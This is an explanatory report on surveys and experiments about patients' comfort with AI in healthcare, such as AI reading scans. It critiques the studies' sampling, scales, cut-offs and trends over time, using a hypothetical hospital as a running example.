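Eastbrook's plan to have a radiologist read every scan resembles the most popular choice. The setting that lets the software report normal scans by itself is closer to the last row. However, the 4.4% covers only those who liked that arrangement best, and others may tolerate it. On another question, 42.9% agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. The question about preferred arrangements also assumed equal accuracy, so the answers don't show what patients would choose if Eastbrook's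 software found more tumours than the radiologist.

Patients also had to choose between AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose reasoning they could follow and AI with "a higher accuracy" whose reasoning they could not. The explainable version was chosen by 70.2%. Busch and colleagues describe this as a preference for explainable AI even if it is slightly less accurate, but the question did not specify how much less. Some patients may have imagined one extra mistake in a thousand scans and others one in ten. The result shows that patients value explanations, but it does not measure how many missed cancers they would accept in exchange.

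Opinions about errors were more divided. 46.5% of respondents preferred AI that hardly ever misses a diagnosis but often gives a false alarm, and 36.3% preferred the reverse. The rest wanted the two errors to be about equally common. These preferences matter for AI that reads scans, because its users can often set it to mark more spots, which finds more tumours but also sends more healthy people for further tests.

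### Why 57.6% and 71.4% can both be right

More respondents said they would rather visit healthcare facilities that use AI (71.4%) than were positive about AI in medicine (57.6%). Busch and colleagues suggest that patients may see AI as a sign that the whole hospital is modern, but they did not test this explanation.

A simpler explanation is that the two questions had different answer options. The general question had a neutral option, which nearly a third of patients chose. The question about where they would go had none, so patients without a firm view had to take a side or leave it blank. The preference for facilities with AI would have reached 71.4% if everyone with an opinion had kept to it and about 42% of the neutral patients had chosen those facilities.

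Answers to a third question support this reading. It asked what patients thought of facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis, and it included a "neutral" option. 62.0% were positive and 9.6% negative. On the question without a neutral option, the favourable share was higher, at 71.4%, but the unfavourable share was about three times as high, at 28.6%. The two questions also differ in wording, so the missing option may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the 71.4% alone would be poor evidence of enthusiasm, because the other 28.6% preferred to go elsewhere.

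### Differences between groups of patients

Women were slightly less likely than men to be positive about AI in medicine (55.6% compared with 59.1%). Age and education had no clear association with this general opinion, although older patients were more worried about losing contact with their doctors.

Attitudes varied more with knowledge of AI. Of the patients who called themselves experts, 83.3% were positive, compared with 38.0% of those who had never heard of AI. Informing patients would not necessarily close this gap, because people who like AI may be more inclined to learn about it. A survey that asks everyone once cannot show whether knowledge improves attitudes.

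The widest gap was between healthy and very ill patients. More than half of those in very poor health were negative about AI in medicine, compared with fewer than 7% of those in very good health. Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or bad experiences with healthcare might explain some of the difference. Seriously ill patients also have more to lose from a mistake.

However, only 199 patients with very poor health answered the question, so a few careless answers could distort the result. In the published lists of answers, "very poor" and "extremely negative" both come first. If the forms used the same order, anyone who ticked the first box on every line would have appeared to be in very poor health and extremely negative about AI. The finding is a good reason for Eastbrook to ask its sickest patients separately, but not a reliable estimate of how many object.

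### Why 13,806 answers may not be representative

Busch and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 385 answers. They used Cochran's formula for estimating a percentage:

$$n=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 385$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, *p* is the expected share of patients who give a certain answer, and *e* is the margin of error, here five percentage points. The team assumed a share of 50% because that requires the largest sample. If researchers drew 385 patients at random many times, the result would be within five points of the true figure in about 95% of the samples. With 13,806 patients, the margin would be less than one point.

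The formula accounts only for chance error in random sampling, but COMFORT used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. Staff at hospitals in the COMFORT network handed out forms or displayed them in places such as waiting rooms, and patients who could fill one in without help decided whether to do so. Just over half of the forms came from radiology departments, where patients tend to be more stable and may already be thinking about diagnostic technology. Patients who were too ill to write, or too wary of AI to want to discuss it, were less likely to be included.

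Busch and colleagues believe that response rates were probably low. This may not matter if the patients who ignored the form have the same opinions as those who completed it, but nobody can check that from the completed forms. Suppose Eastbrook offers a questionnaire to 400 patients, 200 complete it, and 110 of those (55%) say they are comfortable with the scan reader. If 40% of the other 200 are comfortable too, the true figure for all 400 is 47.5%, which is less than half. The true figure could be as low as 27.5% if none of the others are comfortable, or as high as 77.5% if all of them are. Offering the form to 4,000 patients and getting 2,000 replies would leave the same uncertainty about those who did not reply.

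Patients of the same hospital also tend to give similar answers. In COMFORT, about 22% of the variation was between hospitals. To estimate how much this reduces the information in a sample, statisticians can multiply 22% by one less than the number of patients per hospital, then add 1. With an average of 187 patients per hospital, the result is about 42. Dividing the 13,806 answers by 42 suggests that they would carry as much information as roughly 330 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, since hospitals contributed different numbers of patients and the 22% comes from a model of ordered answers rather than of percentages. Busch and colleagues allowed for the similarity within hospitals when they compared groups of patients, and decided against comparing countries.

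The pooled percentages also depend on where the forms came from. Europe supplied 41.7% of the patients and Africa 5.3%, so the 57.6% figure describes the participants rather than patients worldwide.

Better sampling can reduce these problems but not remove them. *Perspectives of Patients About Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* reports a survey of 926 Americans, which a research firm conducted in December 2019 through a panel recruited partly by random selection. The response rate was 54%, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for groups that had replied less often. Weighting can compensate for a shortage of young men, for example, but not if the young men who replied are keener on AI than those who did not. Eastbrook could at least invite every fifth patient on its appointment list instead of leaving forms in the waiting room, offer help to those who cannot complete a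 form alone, and record how many refuse.

### Three scores from the same 200 answers

Suppose Eastbrook's 200 patients answered the question "How comfortable are you with software examining your chest scan?" as follows.

| Answer | Patients | Points each |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 50 | 5 |
| Slightly comfortable | 60 | 4 |
| Neutral | 40 | 3 |
| Slightly uncomfortable | 30 | 2 |
| Uncomfortable | 20 | 1 |

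The managers can add the top two rows and report that 110 of 200 patients, or 55%, are comfortable. If they leave out the 40 neutral answers, the result is 110 of 160, or 69%. They can also report the mean score, (250 + 240 + 120 + 60 + 20) ÷ 200 = 3.45 out of 5.

All three calculations are correct, but they would give readers different impressions. "69% comfortable" sounds like broad approval, and it is accurate only if the report adds that the figure excludes a fifth of the patients. Some of these patients may have no opinion, mixed feelings, or not have understood the question. "55% comfortable" includes them in the total but groups the 60 patients who were only slightly comfortable with the 50 who had no reservations.

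The mean loses the most information. In Eastbrook's survey 50 people were uncomfortable, but the mean would also have been 3.45 if 90 patients had been slightly comfortable and the other 110 neutral. A mean also treats every step on the scale as equal, so moving from "uncomfortable" to "slightly uncomfortable" counts as much as moving from "neutral" to "slightly comfortable". Busch and colleagues avoided this assumption when they compared groups by using a statistical model that relies only on the order of the answers.

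A mean is more informative when reported with the spread. The focus-group study *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* reported average comfort with an ambient scribe as 4.24 out of 5, with answers ranging from 2 to 5. The range shows that at least one person was uneasy. Eastbrook could publish all five numbers, which would let anyone work out the other scores.

### The Acceptability of Intervention Measure

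Hospitals can measure acceptability with an existing free questionnaire, the Acceptability of Intervention Measure, which Weiner, Lewis and colleagues (2017) developed in *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures*. It has four statements. For the AI scan reader, they would be that it "meets my approval", that it "is appealing to me", that "I like" it and that "I welcome" it. Patients respond to each on a five-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", which gives a total between 4 and 20. A University of North Carolina version, *Triple P System Implementation Outcomes Acceptability Appropriateness Feasibility*, gives the reading level as American fifth grade, or about age ten.

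Two companion questionnaires, also with four statements each, measure appropriateness (whether the intervention suits the situation) and feasibility (whether people can carry it out). Weiner and colleagues define acceptability as the perception that something is agreeable, palatable or satisfactory, and measure appropriateness separately, whereas Sekhon and colleagues make it part of acceptability. The four acceptability statements measure a patient's overall judgment but not the reasons for it.

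Weiner and colleagues originally tested the measure on 326 American mental health counsellors, not patients. The counsellors read about a fictional therapist considering a new way of working and rated what she thought of it. Alpha was 0.85 after the researchers dropped a fifth statement, that the therapist had "no objection". Answers to that statement matched the others poorly, probably because someone can have no objection to a thing without liking it.

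Some of the counsellors rated the same story again, typically seven weeks later. After the researchers adjusted for measurement error, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.80, above their minimum of 0.70. Without the adjustment, it works out at about 0.67.

Fioratti, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Translation, cross-cultural adaptation and measurement properties of three implementation measures into Brazilian-Portuguese*, tested the three questionnaires on 104 patients who had received physiotherapy partly by video. Alpha for acceptability was 0.89, but agreement between patients' first answers and a second set one to two weeks later was only moderate, at 0.65. The researchers calculated that one patient's total would have to change by more than four points, a quarter of the range of possible scores, for the change to exceed measurement error. Random errors partly cancel out when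 the scores of a large group are averaged, so the measure is more useful for describing Eastbrook's patients as a whole than for tracking Ruth.

About two-thirds of the Brazilian patients gave the highest possible score. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, which means the questionnaire cannot distinguish satisfied patients from delighted ones or measure further improvement. The effect may be weaker for an AI that reads scans out of patients' sight than for a treatment that patients have chosen and completed, but Eastbrook would have to run a pilot to find out.

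### Overlapping scores and missing cut-offs

Acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility are easier to define separately than to measure separately. In the study by Weiner and colleagues, acceptability and appropriateness scores had a correlation of 0.77. The researchers had planned to use eight stories that combined high and low levels of the three qualities, but they mistakenly left out two in which one of acceptability and appropriateness was high and the other low. In the two remaining stories of that kind, the correlation was only 0.36. This suggests that people can tell the two apart to some extent when a story is written to separate them, but real treatments seldom separate them so clearly.

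Among the Brazilian patients, agreement with "meets my approval" correlated at 0.71 with two of the appropriateness statements, but at no more than 0.65 with the other acceptability statements. Fehlberg, Stark and colleagues (2024), in *Blurring the lines*, found a similar overlap among Australian genetics clinicians, whose three scores correlated with one another at roughly 0.5 to 0.8. They suggest that one questionnaire might be able to replace the others, but want more research first.

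Asking people to rate all 12 statements has drawbacks. *Challenges in measuring acceptability, appropriateness, and feasibility* (O'Halloran, Sutton and Lane-Fall, 2026) reports a survey of staff in a children's intensive care unit, in which the median answer to every statement was 4 out of 5. Nearly everyone who abandoned the survey did so at these statements. The researchers could not establish why, but the near-identical wording is one likely reason. Patients would also struggle with some of the feasibility statements. Ruth, for example, has no way to judge whether a scan reader is "implementable".

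No agreed score separates acceptable from unacceptable. *The California adverse childhood experiences screening roll-out* used the measure and noted that cut-offs were not yet available, so research teams have set their own. Akinajo, Banke-Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Intravenous iron for anaemia in pregnancy*, counted 15 to 20 points as high and 10 to 14 as moderate. Their lowest band starts at 5, although someone who completely disagrees with all four statements scores 4. In *From research to practice*, a study of a questionnaire about falls, "high" starts at 16. O'Halloran and colleagues considered any score above 3 out of 5 favourable, equivalent to a total above 12.

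A patient who agrees with three of the statements and is neutral about the fourth scores 15. That would count as high acceptability under the bands Akinajo and colleagues used, but moderate under those in the falls study. If Eastbrook chose its bands after seeing the scores, it could describe the same patients either way.

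## How comfort varies with the task, the patient and the year

Without an agreed cut-off, Eastbrook's managers might judge their own result, 55% comfortable with the scan reader, against surveys from elsewhere. They would find figures from 4% to 87%. The surveys differ in the task they describe, how closely a clinician supervises the AI and who answered. Several published in 2025 or 2026 contain answers collected earlier, from 2022 to 2024.

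### With and without a radiologist

The sharpest contrast comes from breast screening. Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, surveyed 518 women who came for mammograms at a Dallas hospital between February and August 2023. Of these women, 71.0% preferred AI as a second reader, while only 4.4% were comfortable with AI reading their mammogram alone.

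Doubts about accuracy don't explain most of this gap. About 43% of the women thought AI would detect breast cancer as well as a radiologist, and another 15% thought it would do better. So at least half of the women thought AI would match or outperform a radiologist and still did not want it to work alone.

The women also wanted more checks on the AI than on the radiologist. If AI found something abnormal, 88.9% would ask for a radiologist's review before booking another examination, while 51.3% would ask for an AI review of a radiologist's finding. If the two disagreed, 94.2% would still come back for the examination when only the radiologist had found something abnormal, and 92.6% when only the AI had. These answers do not support letting the software report normal scans by itself at Eastbrook, because a false alarm does a woman little harm, but a false all-clear leaves her cancer untreated.

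Only 14.8% of the women who had a mammogram in those months took the survey, although the respondents were similar to the other women in age and ethnicity.

Patients in Jordan had a similar preference for supervision. For *Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare*, Al-Dabbas, Khandakji and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 patients in seven hospitals between July and October 2025. Of 25 statements, patients agreed most that they prefer AI to work alongside the physician (an average of 4.47 out of 5). The statement that they would accept a diagnosis from AI "proven more accurate than doctors" averaged 3.41, not far above "not sure", and opinions on it varied much more.

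*Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, the London survey of 162 people who came for scans between September 2023 and January 2024, reports strong opposition to autonomous AI decisions, but its evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The conclusion rests on a question about whether doctors should be responsible if AI is used for medical decisions, and 71% said they should be. A patient could accept a scan reader that works alone and still want a doctor to answer for its mistakes. More relevant is that half of the patients would not trust a computer to make medical decisions, while 23% would. These answers suggest that many patients would dislike an autonomous reader, but they don't show how many would refuse one.

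### Images, treatment, queues and chatbots

Patients' comfort depends on the task as well as on supervision. *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports the answers of 300 patients at a Los Angeles hospital between January and October 2024. Of these, 55.2% were comfortable with AI helping to read their images and 58.3% with robot-assisted surgery, but only 34.7% with chatbots. The most common worry, shared by 70.0%, was that AI would harm their relationship with the surgeon.

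Comfort also varied between clinics in the same hospital. Joint replacement patients were the most comfortable with robots, while patients in the hand and cancer clinics were more willing to have AI involved in their diagnosis. The researchers suggest that familiarity may be the reason, since surgeons already use robots for many hip and knee replacements.

Comfort with AI fell as the stakes rose in a web survey of 241 people in Germany with multiple sclerosis, a long-term disease of the nervous system. Inojosa, Masanneck and colleagues (2026) call this pattern a "responsibility gradient" in *Exploring attitudes and acceptance of artificial intelligence in multiple sclerosis*. Of the respondents, 54.4% were comfortable with AI for helping to manage the disease, 50.2% for detecting symptoms, 38.6% for choosing a treatment and 35.3% for diagnosis.

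Inojosa and colleagues describe their survey as covering eight clinical domains, but only four of its eight questions concern comfort with a clinical use. The other four are about whether patients are optimistic about AI, want more of it, would prefer a treatment centre that has it, and would like a tool made for their disease. The statistical test for the gradient covered all eight questions, so it mixes general enthusiasm with comfort. But the 19-point gap in comfort between managing the disease and diagnosing it, among the same 241 people, is too large to be due to chance.

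*What do patients think about AI in healthcare?* (2026), from the European Patients' Forum, an umbrella group for patient organisations, found a different order. It reports 874 answers from 2025, in which more people were comfortable with AI diagnosing diseases (54%) than with AI monitoring and predicting health conditions (43%). Comfort with AI in surgery was also low, at 43%, although surgery came first among the orthopaedic patients. The order may differ because people with multiple sclerosis already have their diagnosis and would benefit more from help with daily management. Whatever the reason, Eastbrook can't work out how patients will feel about a tool from its medical stakes alone.

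For *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2026), Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues surveyed 198 patients with MRI appointments in Aachen, Germany, between December 2022 and October 2023. The 161 who completed a revised version of the form were asked where they favoured using AI. Support was 87.2% for diagnostics and 73.1% for therapy, but only 28.2% for triage. Nearly three-quarters of the patients who favoured medical AI in general rejected it for triage. The researchers suspect that people fear triage because they don't understand how it works, and that uncertainty about AI adds to the fear.

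British patients were less opposed to AI triage. Hussein, Rizk and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, surveyed 120 people at breast clinics in Burton and London between August and December 2025. AI-assisted triage was acceptable to 44.5%, and 50% accepted AI alongside clinicians for reading breast images. Respondents may have taken "assisted" to mean that a person would still decide, whereas the Aachen question was about using AI to select patients and put them in order. Only about one in six respondents were uncomfortable with AI reading the images, and the others who did not accept it were neutral or did not know.

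### Which patients are more comfortable

Comfort with technology is the most consistent difference between patients who welcome medical AI and those who do not. Among people in the British breast clinics who gave a definite opinion, 56 of the 67 who were comfortable with technology accepted AI image reading, compared with two of the 11 who were not. The orthopaedic patients who used less technology were also less comfortable with AI in diagnosis and surgery.

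Inojosa and colleagues found that people with multiple sclerosis who used AI at least once a week scored 0.58 points higher on a five-point scale of attitudes to AI than those who used it less. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, education, disability and other characteristics. But weekly users were not clearly more positive about AI in diagnosis, so people who are used to AI may still want a doctor to diagnose them.

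In Jordan, patients' readiness to use medical AI, scored out of 5, was 0.22 points higher with each step up in self-rated digital skill, from low to moderate to high. As with knowledge of AI, this link does not show that teaching digital skills would make patients more comfortable. Education, digital skill, age, gender and past use of AI health apps together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the Jordanian patients' readiness, so group membership is also a poor guide to an individual's opinion.

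The findings on education are less consistent. Jordanian patients who had not finished high school scored half a point lower on readiness than those with a bachelor's degree. In Dallas, women with more than a college degree had about twice the odds of agreeing to AI (an odds ratio of 2.05). If half of the other women agreed, about 67% of the highly educated women would have agreed.

Education made no clear difference among the people with multiple sclerosis. The orthopaedic patients with more education were more comfortable with robotic surgery but not with AI in diagnosis. In Aachen, educated patients were more likely to approve of AI, but the link disappeared when Baldus and colleagues considered nine characteristics together, including knowledge of AI. Only about 20 patients had withheld approval of AI in diagnostics, too few to separate the effects of nine characteristics, so this result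 is weak evidence that education does not matter.

Small samples also make it hard to compare ethnic groups. Black women in Dallas had 0.38 times the odds of White women of agreeing to AI, so if 70% of White women agreed, about 47% of Black women would. The London survey found no difference by ethnicity, but it included only 30 Black and 16 Asian patients. The orthopaedic survey, which included 27 Black patients, found no ethnic difference in comfort.

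Concern about bias differed more consistently by race and ethnicity. Black and Hispanic women in Dallas worried more than White women that AI would be biased, as did non-White patients in Los Angeles. A hospital that asked only about comfort could miss this concern. However, Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, found that White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to know when AI contributes to a diagnosis.

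Age had no clear link with acceptance in Dallas, Aachen, London, Jordan or the British breast clinics. Among people with multiple sclerosis, older people were less comfortable with AI managing their disease, but not less comfortable with the other clinical uses.

The orthopaedic paper is inconsistent about age. Its text describes older patients as less comfortable with AI in diagnosis, but in its statistical model, comfort rises by 0.019 points for each year of age, or about 0.4 points over 20 years. A reversed scale does not explain this, because both the text and the model show greater comfort among men and people at ease with technology. Until the researchers correct the text or the model, the paper cannot be used as evidence about age.

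Women were more reserved about AI than men in some surveys. In London, women objected more to losing personal interaction and rated doctors more favourably compared with AI. In Los Angeles, men were more comfortable than women with AI in both diagnosis and surgery. Among people with multiple sclerosis, men also had higher scores, but the difference disappeared after Inojosa and colleagues adjusted for AI use and other characteristics. Gender had no independent effect in Aachen, or on readiness in Jordan.

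The evidence on illness is also mixed. Busch and colleagues' COMFORT survey found the most negative opinions among the sickest patients, but disability had no independent link with attitudes among people with multiple sclerosis. Hussein and colleagues report that people who had had breast cancer were less likely to accept AI image reading, with a *p* value of 0.02. If medical history made no difference, a difference this large would arise by chance only 2% of the time. However, the counts in their paper do not support that figure. Of those who took a side, 15 of 22 people with a previous cancer accepted AI, as did 36 of 45 with no such history and eight of 13 who had had concerns but no cancer. The standard test on these counts gives a *p* value of about 0.32.

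Illness in the family may affect how much checking people want. Women in Dallas whose mother, sister or daughter had had breast cancer were as willing as other women to have AI read their mammograms, but more likely to want a second reading of an abnormal result, whether AI or a radiologist had found it. Ruth, who fears lung cancer, might likewise accept the scan reader but want a second opinion on anything it marks.

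### Members of patient organisations

The European Patients' Forum sent its questionnaire to its member organisations "and beyond" rather than recruiting respondents in hospital waiting rooms. Data Saves Lives' *Take part in a Survey on the Use of AI in Healthcare* openly invited patients, carers and patient representatives to complete it in any of 25 languages until 21 August 2025. Nobody can calculate a response rate, because the number of people who saw the invitation is unknown.

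People who join a patient organisation may know more about their illness and have more experience of hospitals than other patients. Representatives may also answer on behalf of the people they represent. The Forum published a position paper on AI in 2023 and campaigns for transparency and human oversight, so some respondents had probably already seen these arguments. Knowing what AI can do and how it can fail could make them either more favourable to it or more critical.

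The answers are compatible with both. Nearly all respondents (98%) saw possible benefits, while 68% were concerned about biased decisions. Only 27.3% of the orthopaedic patients shared this concern, which might suggest that membership makes people more alert to bias. But 63.2% of the women in Dallas did too, and they were ordinary screening patients. The 98% should also be treated with caution, because the Forum reports that another 2% saw no benefits and 6% did not know. These figures add up to 106%, so some people must have ticked more than one answer.

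Eastbrook could put the same questions to its patient advisory group and to a sample of its other patients. By comparing the answers, managers could judge how far to rely on the advisory group to speak for other patients.

### Whether comfort is falling

In a poll for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% of American adults were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who believed AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes the decline to the usual hype cycle, in which people expect too much of a new technology and then learn its limits. He expects support to rise again within two to five years.

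Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall between the two polls. Each poll had about 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The margin for the difference between them is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about five points, and the fall was twice that.

A change in the sample is also unlikely to explain all of it. The polling company, SSRS, used the same panel in May 2024 and January 2026, interviewed nearly everyone online and weighted both samples to match the adult population. But it did not interview the same people twice, and AI enthusiasts may have been less willing to take part in 2026.

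In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) asked the same 5,899 people in Denmark the same question in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and again in 2024. The share who thought that the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who thought the opposite doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. The participants' average age was 65 and about half had diabetes, so they do not represent all Danes. The preceding questions also changed between the two surveys, which may have affected the answers.

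Wording is a more serious problem for the Ohio State polls. Neither press release includes the question about openness, and the original announcement, by the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2024), does not mention the 52%. In a video about the new poll, the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) puts the share "comfortable using AI in their health care" at 40% and calls the 2024 survey "similar". The 40% may come from a separate question or be an imprecise report of the 42%. If the question changed between the polls, the new wording could explain some of the ten-point fall.

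Joining polls with different questions can create a false trend. *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 adults. According to the news site IT-Online, 39% would be comfortable if their provider relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosis. The Ohio State question was about using AI as part of someone's care, which implies a smaller role than relying on it. Placing the Pew figure before the Ohio State figures would suggest that comfort jumped from 39% to 52% in about a year and then fell to 42%, but the jump may never have happened.

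Two studies that repeated their questions found no overall decline in comfort. *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics* (Rader, Gertz and colleagues, 2026) compares surveys of about 3,100 American adults in May 2023 and a similar number in November 2025. Comfort with AI-led primary care fell by one percentage point, well within the range of chance, although many more people had heard "a lot" about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, by the second survey.

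Average comfort was stable, but it fell by nine points among Democrats and rose by about five among Republicans. It also fell by about eight points among adults under 35. Some people may have changed party between the surveys, which would alter the two groups even if nobody changed their mind about AI. The study does not necessarily conflict with the Ohio State polls, which started a year later. Comfort might have risen until 2024 and fallen since, and two surveys at either end would not show that.

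*Changes in the acceptance of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Suzuki, Tamori and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to the same questionnaire from 600 members of the public in Japan in 2018 and 300 in 2025. Average willingness to use medical AI was 3.23 out of 5 in 2018 and 3.35 in 2025, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2025 sample was better educated, with 60% holding university degrees compared with 47% in 2018. If more educated people in Japan are more willing to use medical AI, as in some of the other surveys, this could have hidden a small decline.

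The European Patients' Forum also found broadly stable opinions in its surveys of 2021, 2023 and 2025. The main change was that the share of respondents who valued AI for helping patients manage their own treatment rose from about 50% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

### Whether "AI" still means the same thing

People's answers can also change because they now imagine something else when they hear "AI". *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a study of European heart patients, suggests that AI was an abstract idea for many people until ChatGPT and similar tools appeared. In August 2024, 33% of American adults said they had ever used a chatbot, and in June 2026, 51% said they use one (Pew Research Center, 2026). The newer question seems stricter because it leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the growth is probably real.

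The orthopaedic results show how much reported comfort with AI could depend on which tool people picture. Suppose everyone in a first survey pictures software that reads images, and 55.2% are comfortable with it. In a second survey, half picture a chatbot instead, with which only 34.7% are comfortable. Overall comfort would fall about ten points, to 45%, without anyone changing their opinion of either tool.

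The Danish study is a partial test of whether using ChatGPT changed what people meant by AI. If it did, opinions should have moved differently among those who had tried it. The share who saw mainly benefits fell by 5.8 points both among users (from 61.5% to 55.7%) and among everyone else (from 35.1% to 29.3%). Isaksen and colleagues stress that people who were positive in 2022 were more likely to remain so if they had used ChatGPT, but a larger share of users were positive to begin with. The test is only partial because most non-users had heard of ChatGPT, and news reports could have changed their idea of AI too.

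Researchers can limit the problem by describing the tool. In both years, Suzuki and colleagues defined medical AI as AI that determines diagnoses and treatment plans without a physician, which may be one reason their results hardly changed. The 2024 Ohio State poll found that 70% were comfortable with AI taking notes during an appointment. If the pollsters repeated that question, a fall in comfort would be easier to interpret than a fall in openness to "AI", because note-taking means much the same as it did in 2024.

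### Comparing one survey with another

Two of the surveys were done in Germany and asked about AI in diagnosis, but one found 87.2% in favour and the other found 35.3% comfortable. The table shows both with the other results on images and diagnosis.

| Survey | When patients answered | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldus and colleagues, Aachen | December 2022 to October 2023 | In favour of AI in diagnostics | 87.2% |
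| European Patients’ Forum | 2025 | Comfortable with AI analysing test results and images | 72% |
| Ozcan and colleagues, Dallas | February to August 2023 | Prefer AI as a second reader of mammograms | 71.0% |
| *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedic Surgery*, Los Angeles | January to October 2024 | Comfortable with AI helping to read images | 55.2% |
| Hussein and colleagues, Burton and London | August to December 2025 | Comfortable with AI alongside clinicians reading breast images | 50% |
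| Inojosa and colleagues, Germany | Published in July 2026 | Comfortable with AI for diagnosis | 35.3% |

Readers can't use these percentages to rank countries, hospitals or illnesses. The Aachen patients ticked the uses they favoured from a list, so someone with mild reservations could still tick diagnostics. The people with multiple sclerosis answered on a five-point scale, and those who chose the middle did not count as comfortable. Favouring a tool also differs from being at ease with it, as Ruth's answers showed.

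Differences within a survey are more reliable than differences between surveys, because the same people answered in the same format. The orthopaedic patients were less comfortable with chatbots than with AI that helps to read images, even if neither percentage would be the same in another hospital. Comparisons over time need the same wording and a similar sample, preferably the same people. For patient groups, the direction of a difference is easier to compare across surveys than its size. Several surveys with different scales found that people at ease with technology were more accepting, but a gap of 0.58 points on one scale cannot be compared with an odds ratio from another.

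If Eastbrook wants an outside benchmark for its 55%, it will have to copy another hospital's question and answer options and approach patients the same way. It could use the Dallas question about a second reader, for example, but it would still be comparing women at a routine screening with people like Ruth, who already have a cough.

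## How information and wording change the answers

A survey in which everyone gets the same questions can show how many patients are uncomfortable with AI, but not what causes the discomfort. The Dallas women who did not want AI alone to read their mammograms may have been worried about its mistakes, about who would be responsible for them, or about hearing bad news from a machine. Researchers can ask for reasons, but people do not always know what influenced them.

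In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a short scenario and compare their answers. Suppose half of Eastbrook's patients read that a radiologist checks every scan, and the other half read that the software reports normal scans by itself. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in age, health and fondness for technology. If their average comfort differs by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

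### Fifty-four versions of one hospital

Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, used this method with 3,030 people in Germany between December 2023 and February 2024. Participants read about a municipal hospital that uses AI to relieve its doctors. The researchers varied who makes the decisions, what happens to costs, how often the AI is wrong compared with doctors, and whether doctors can trace and monitor what it does. The sentence about decisions had two versions and the other three sentences had three each, which made 54 scenarios. Each person read one scenario about diagnosis and one about treatment, in random order, and rated their support from 1 (fully in favour) to 7 (complete rejection).

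Average opinion was close to neutral, at 4.3 for diagnosis and 4.4 for treatment. The table shows how each feature changed the ratings for diagnosis. Positive numbers mean more opposition.

| What the scenario said | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone and tells the patient | Doctors decide and tell the patient | +0.41 |
| AI is wrong more often than doctors | Wrong equally often | +0.78 |
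| AI is wrong less often than doctors | Wrong equally often | −0.70 |
| Doctors cannot trace the AI, and nobody monitors it | Traceable and constantly monitored | +0.86 |
| Partly traceable, monitored from time to time | Traceable and constantly monitored | +0.18 |
| Costs double over ten years | Costs stay about the same | +0.47 |
| Costs halve over ten years | Costs stay about the same | +0.07 (could be chance) |

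Describing the AI as untraceable and unmonitored had the largest single effect on support, but Kühne and colleagues rank reliability as the most important feature. Reliability explained up to 10.5% of the variation in people's answers, compared with up to 4.0% for transparency and no more than 1.5% for costs or autonomy. Reliability explained more because the sentences describing it covered a wider range. Support differed by 1.48 points (0.78 + 0.70) between an AI that is wrong more often than doctors and one that is wrong less often. If every scenario had described an AI at least as accurate as doctors, reliability would have explained only about as much as transparency.

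Kühne and colleagues describe the role of autonomy as minor, but letting the AI decide alone had more than half as large an effect as making it less accurate than doctors. Eastbrook could use the numbers to estimate how patients would weigh supervision against accuracy. An AI that works alone but makes fewer mistakes than doctors would score 0.41 − 0.70 = −0.29, so it would be slightly more popular than a supervised AI that is only as accurate as doctors. This assumes the effects add up. The researchers did not test combinations, and people might care more about accuracy when nobody checks the result.

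Two of the features also combine things that a hospital could separate. The autonomous AI both makes the decision and communicates it, so some people may have objected only to hearing a diagnosis from a machine. The least transparent AI is both untraceable and unmonitored, so the experiment cannot show how people would feel about an AI whose reasoning can't be followed but whose results are closely monitored.

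The 3,030 participants came from a randomly drawn panel of the general population, which makes the sample better than most. However, immigrants and their children were overrepresented and the researchers did not weight the answers, so the average of 4.3 is not an estimate of German opinion. The effects of the wording are more trustworthy, but all four features together explained at most 16.8% of the variation, so most of the difference between people came from something other than the description of the AI.

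People judged AI in diagnosis and treatment almost identically. They also gave similar answers when asked how risky the AI was and how likely they were to receive personalised care. This fits the German survey of people with multiple sclerosis, in which comfort with AI for diagnosis and for treatment choice differed by only about three points. The larger gaps in earlier surveys were between tasks that have less in common, such as reading images and running a chatbot.

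### The belief that AI overlooks what is unique

Earlier experiments tried to explain why people would turn down a machine that performs as well as a doctor. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) proposed "uniqueness neglect", the concern that AI is less able than a person to account for a patient's individual characteristics and circumstances. In one of the paper's studies, 26% of participants signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40% for one by a health professional, according to *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* (Esmaeilzadeh, 2021).

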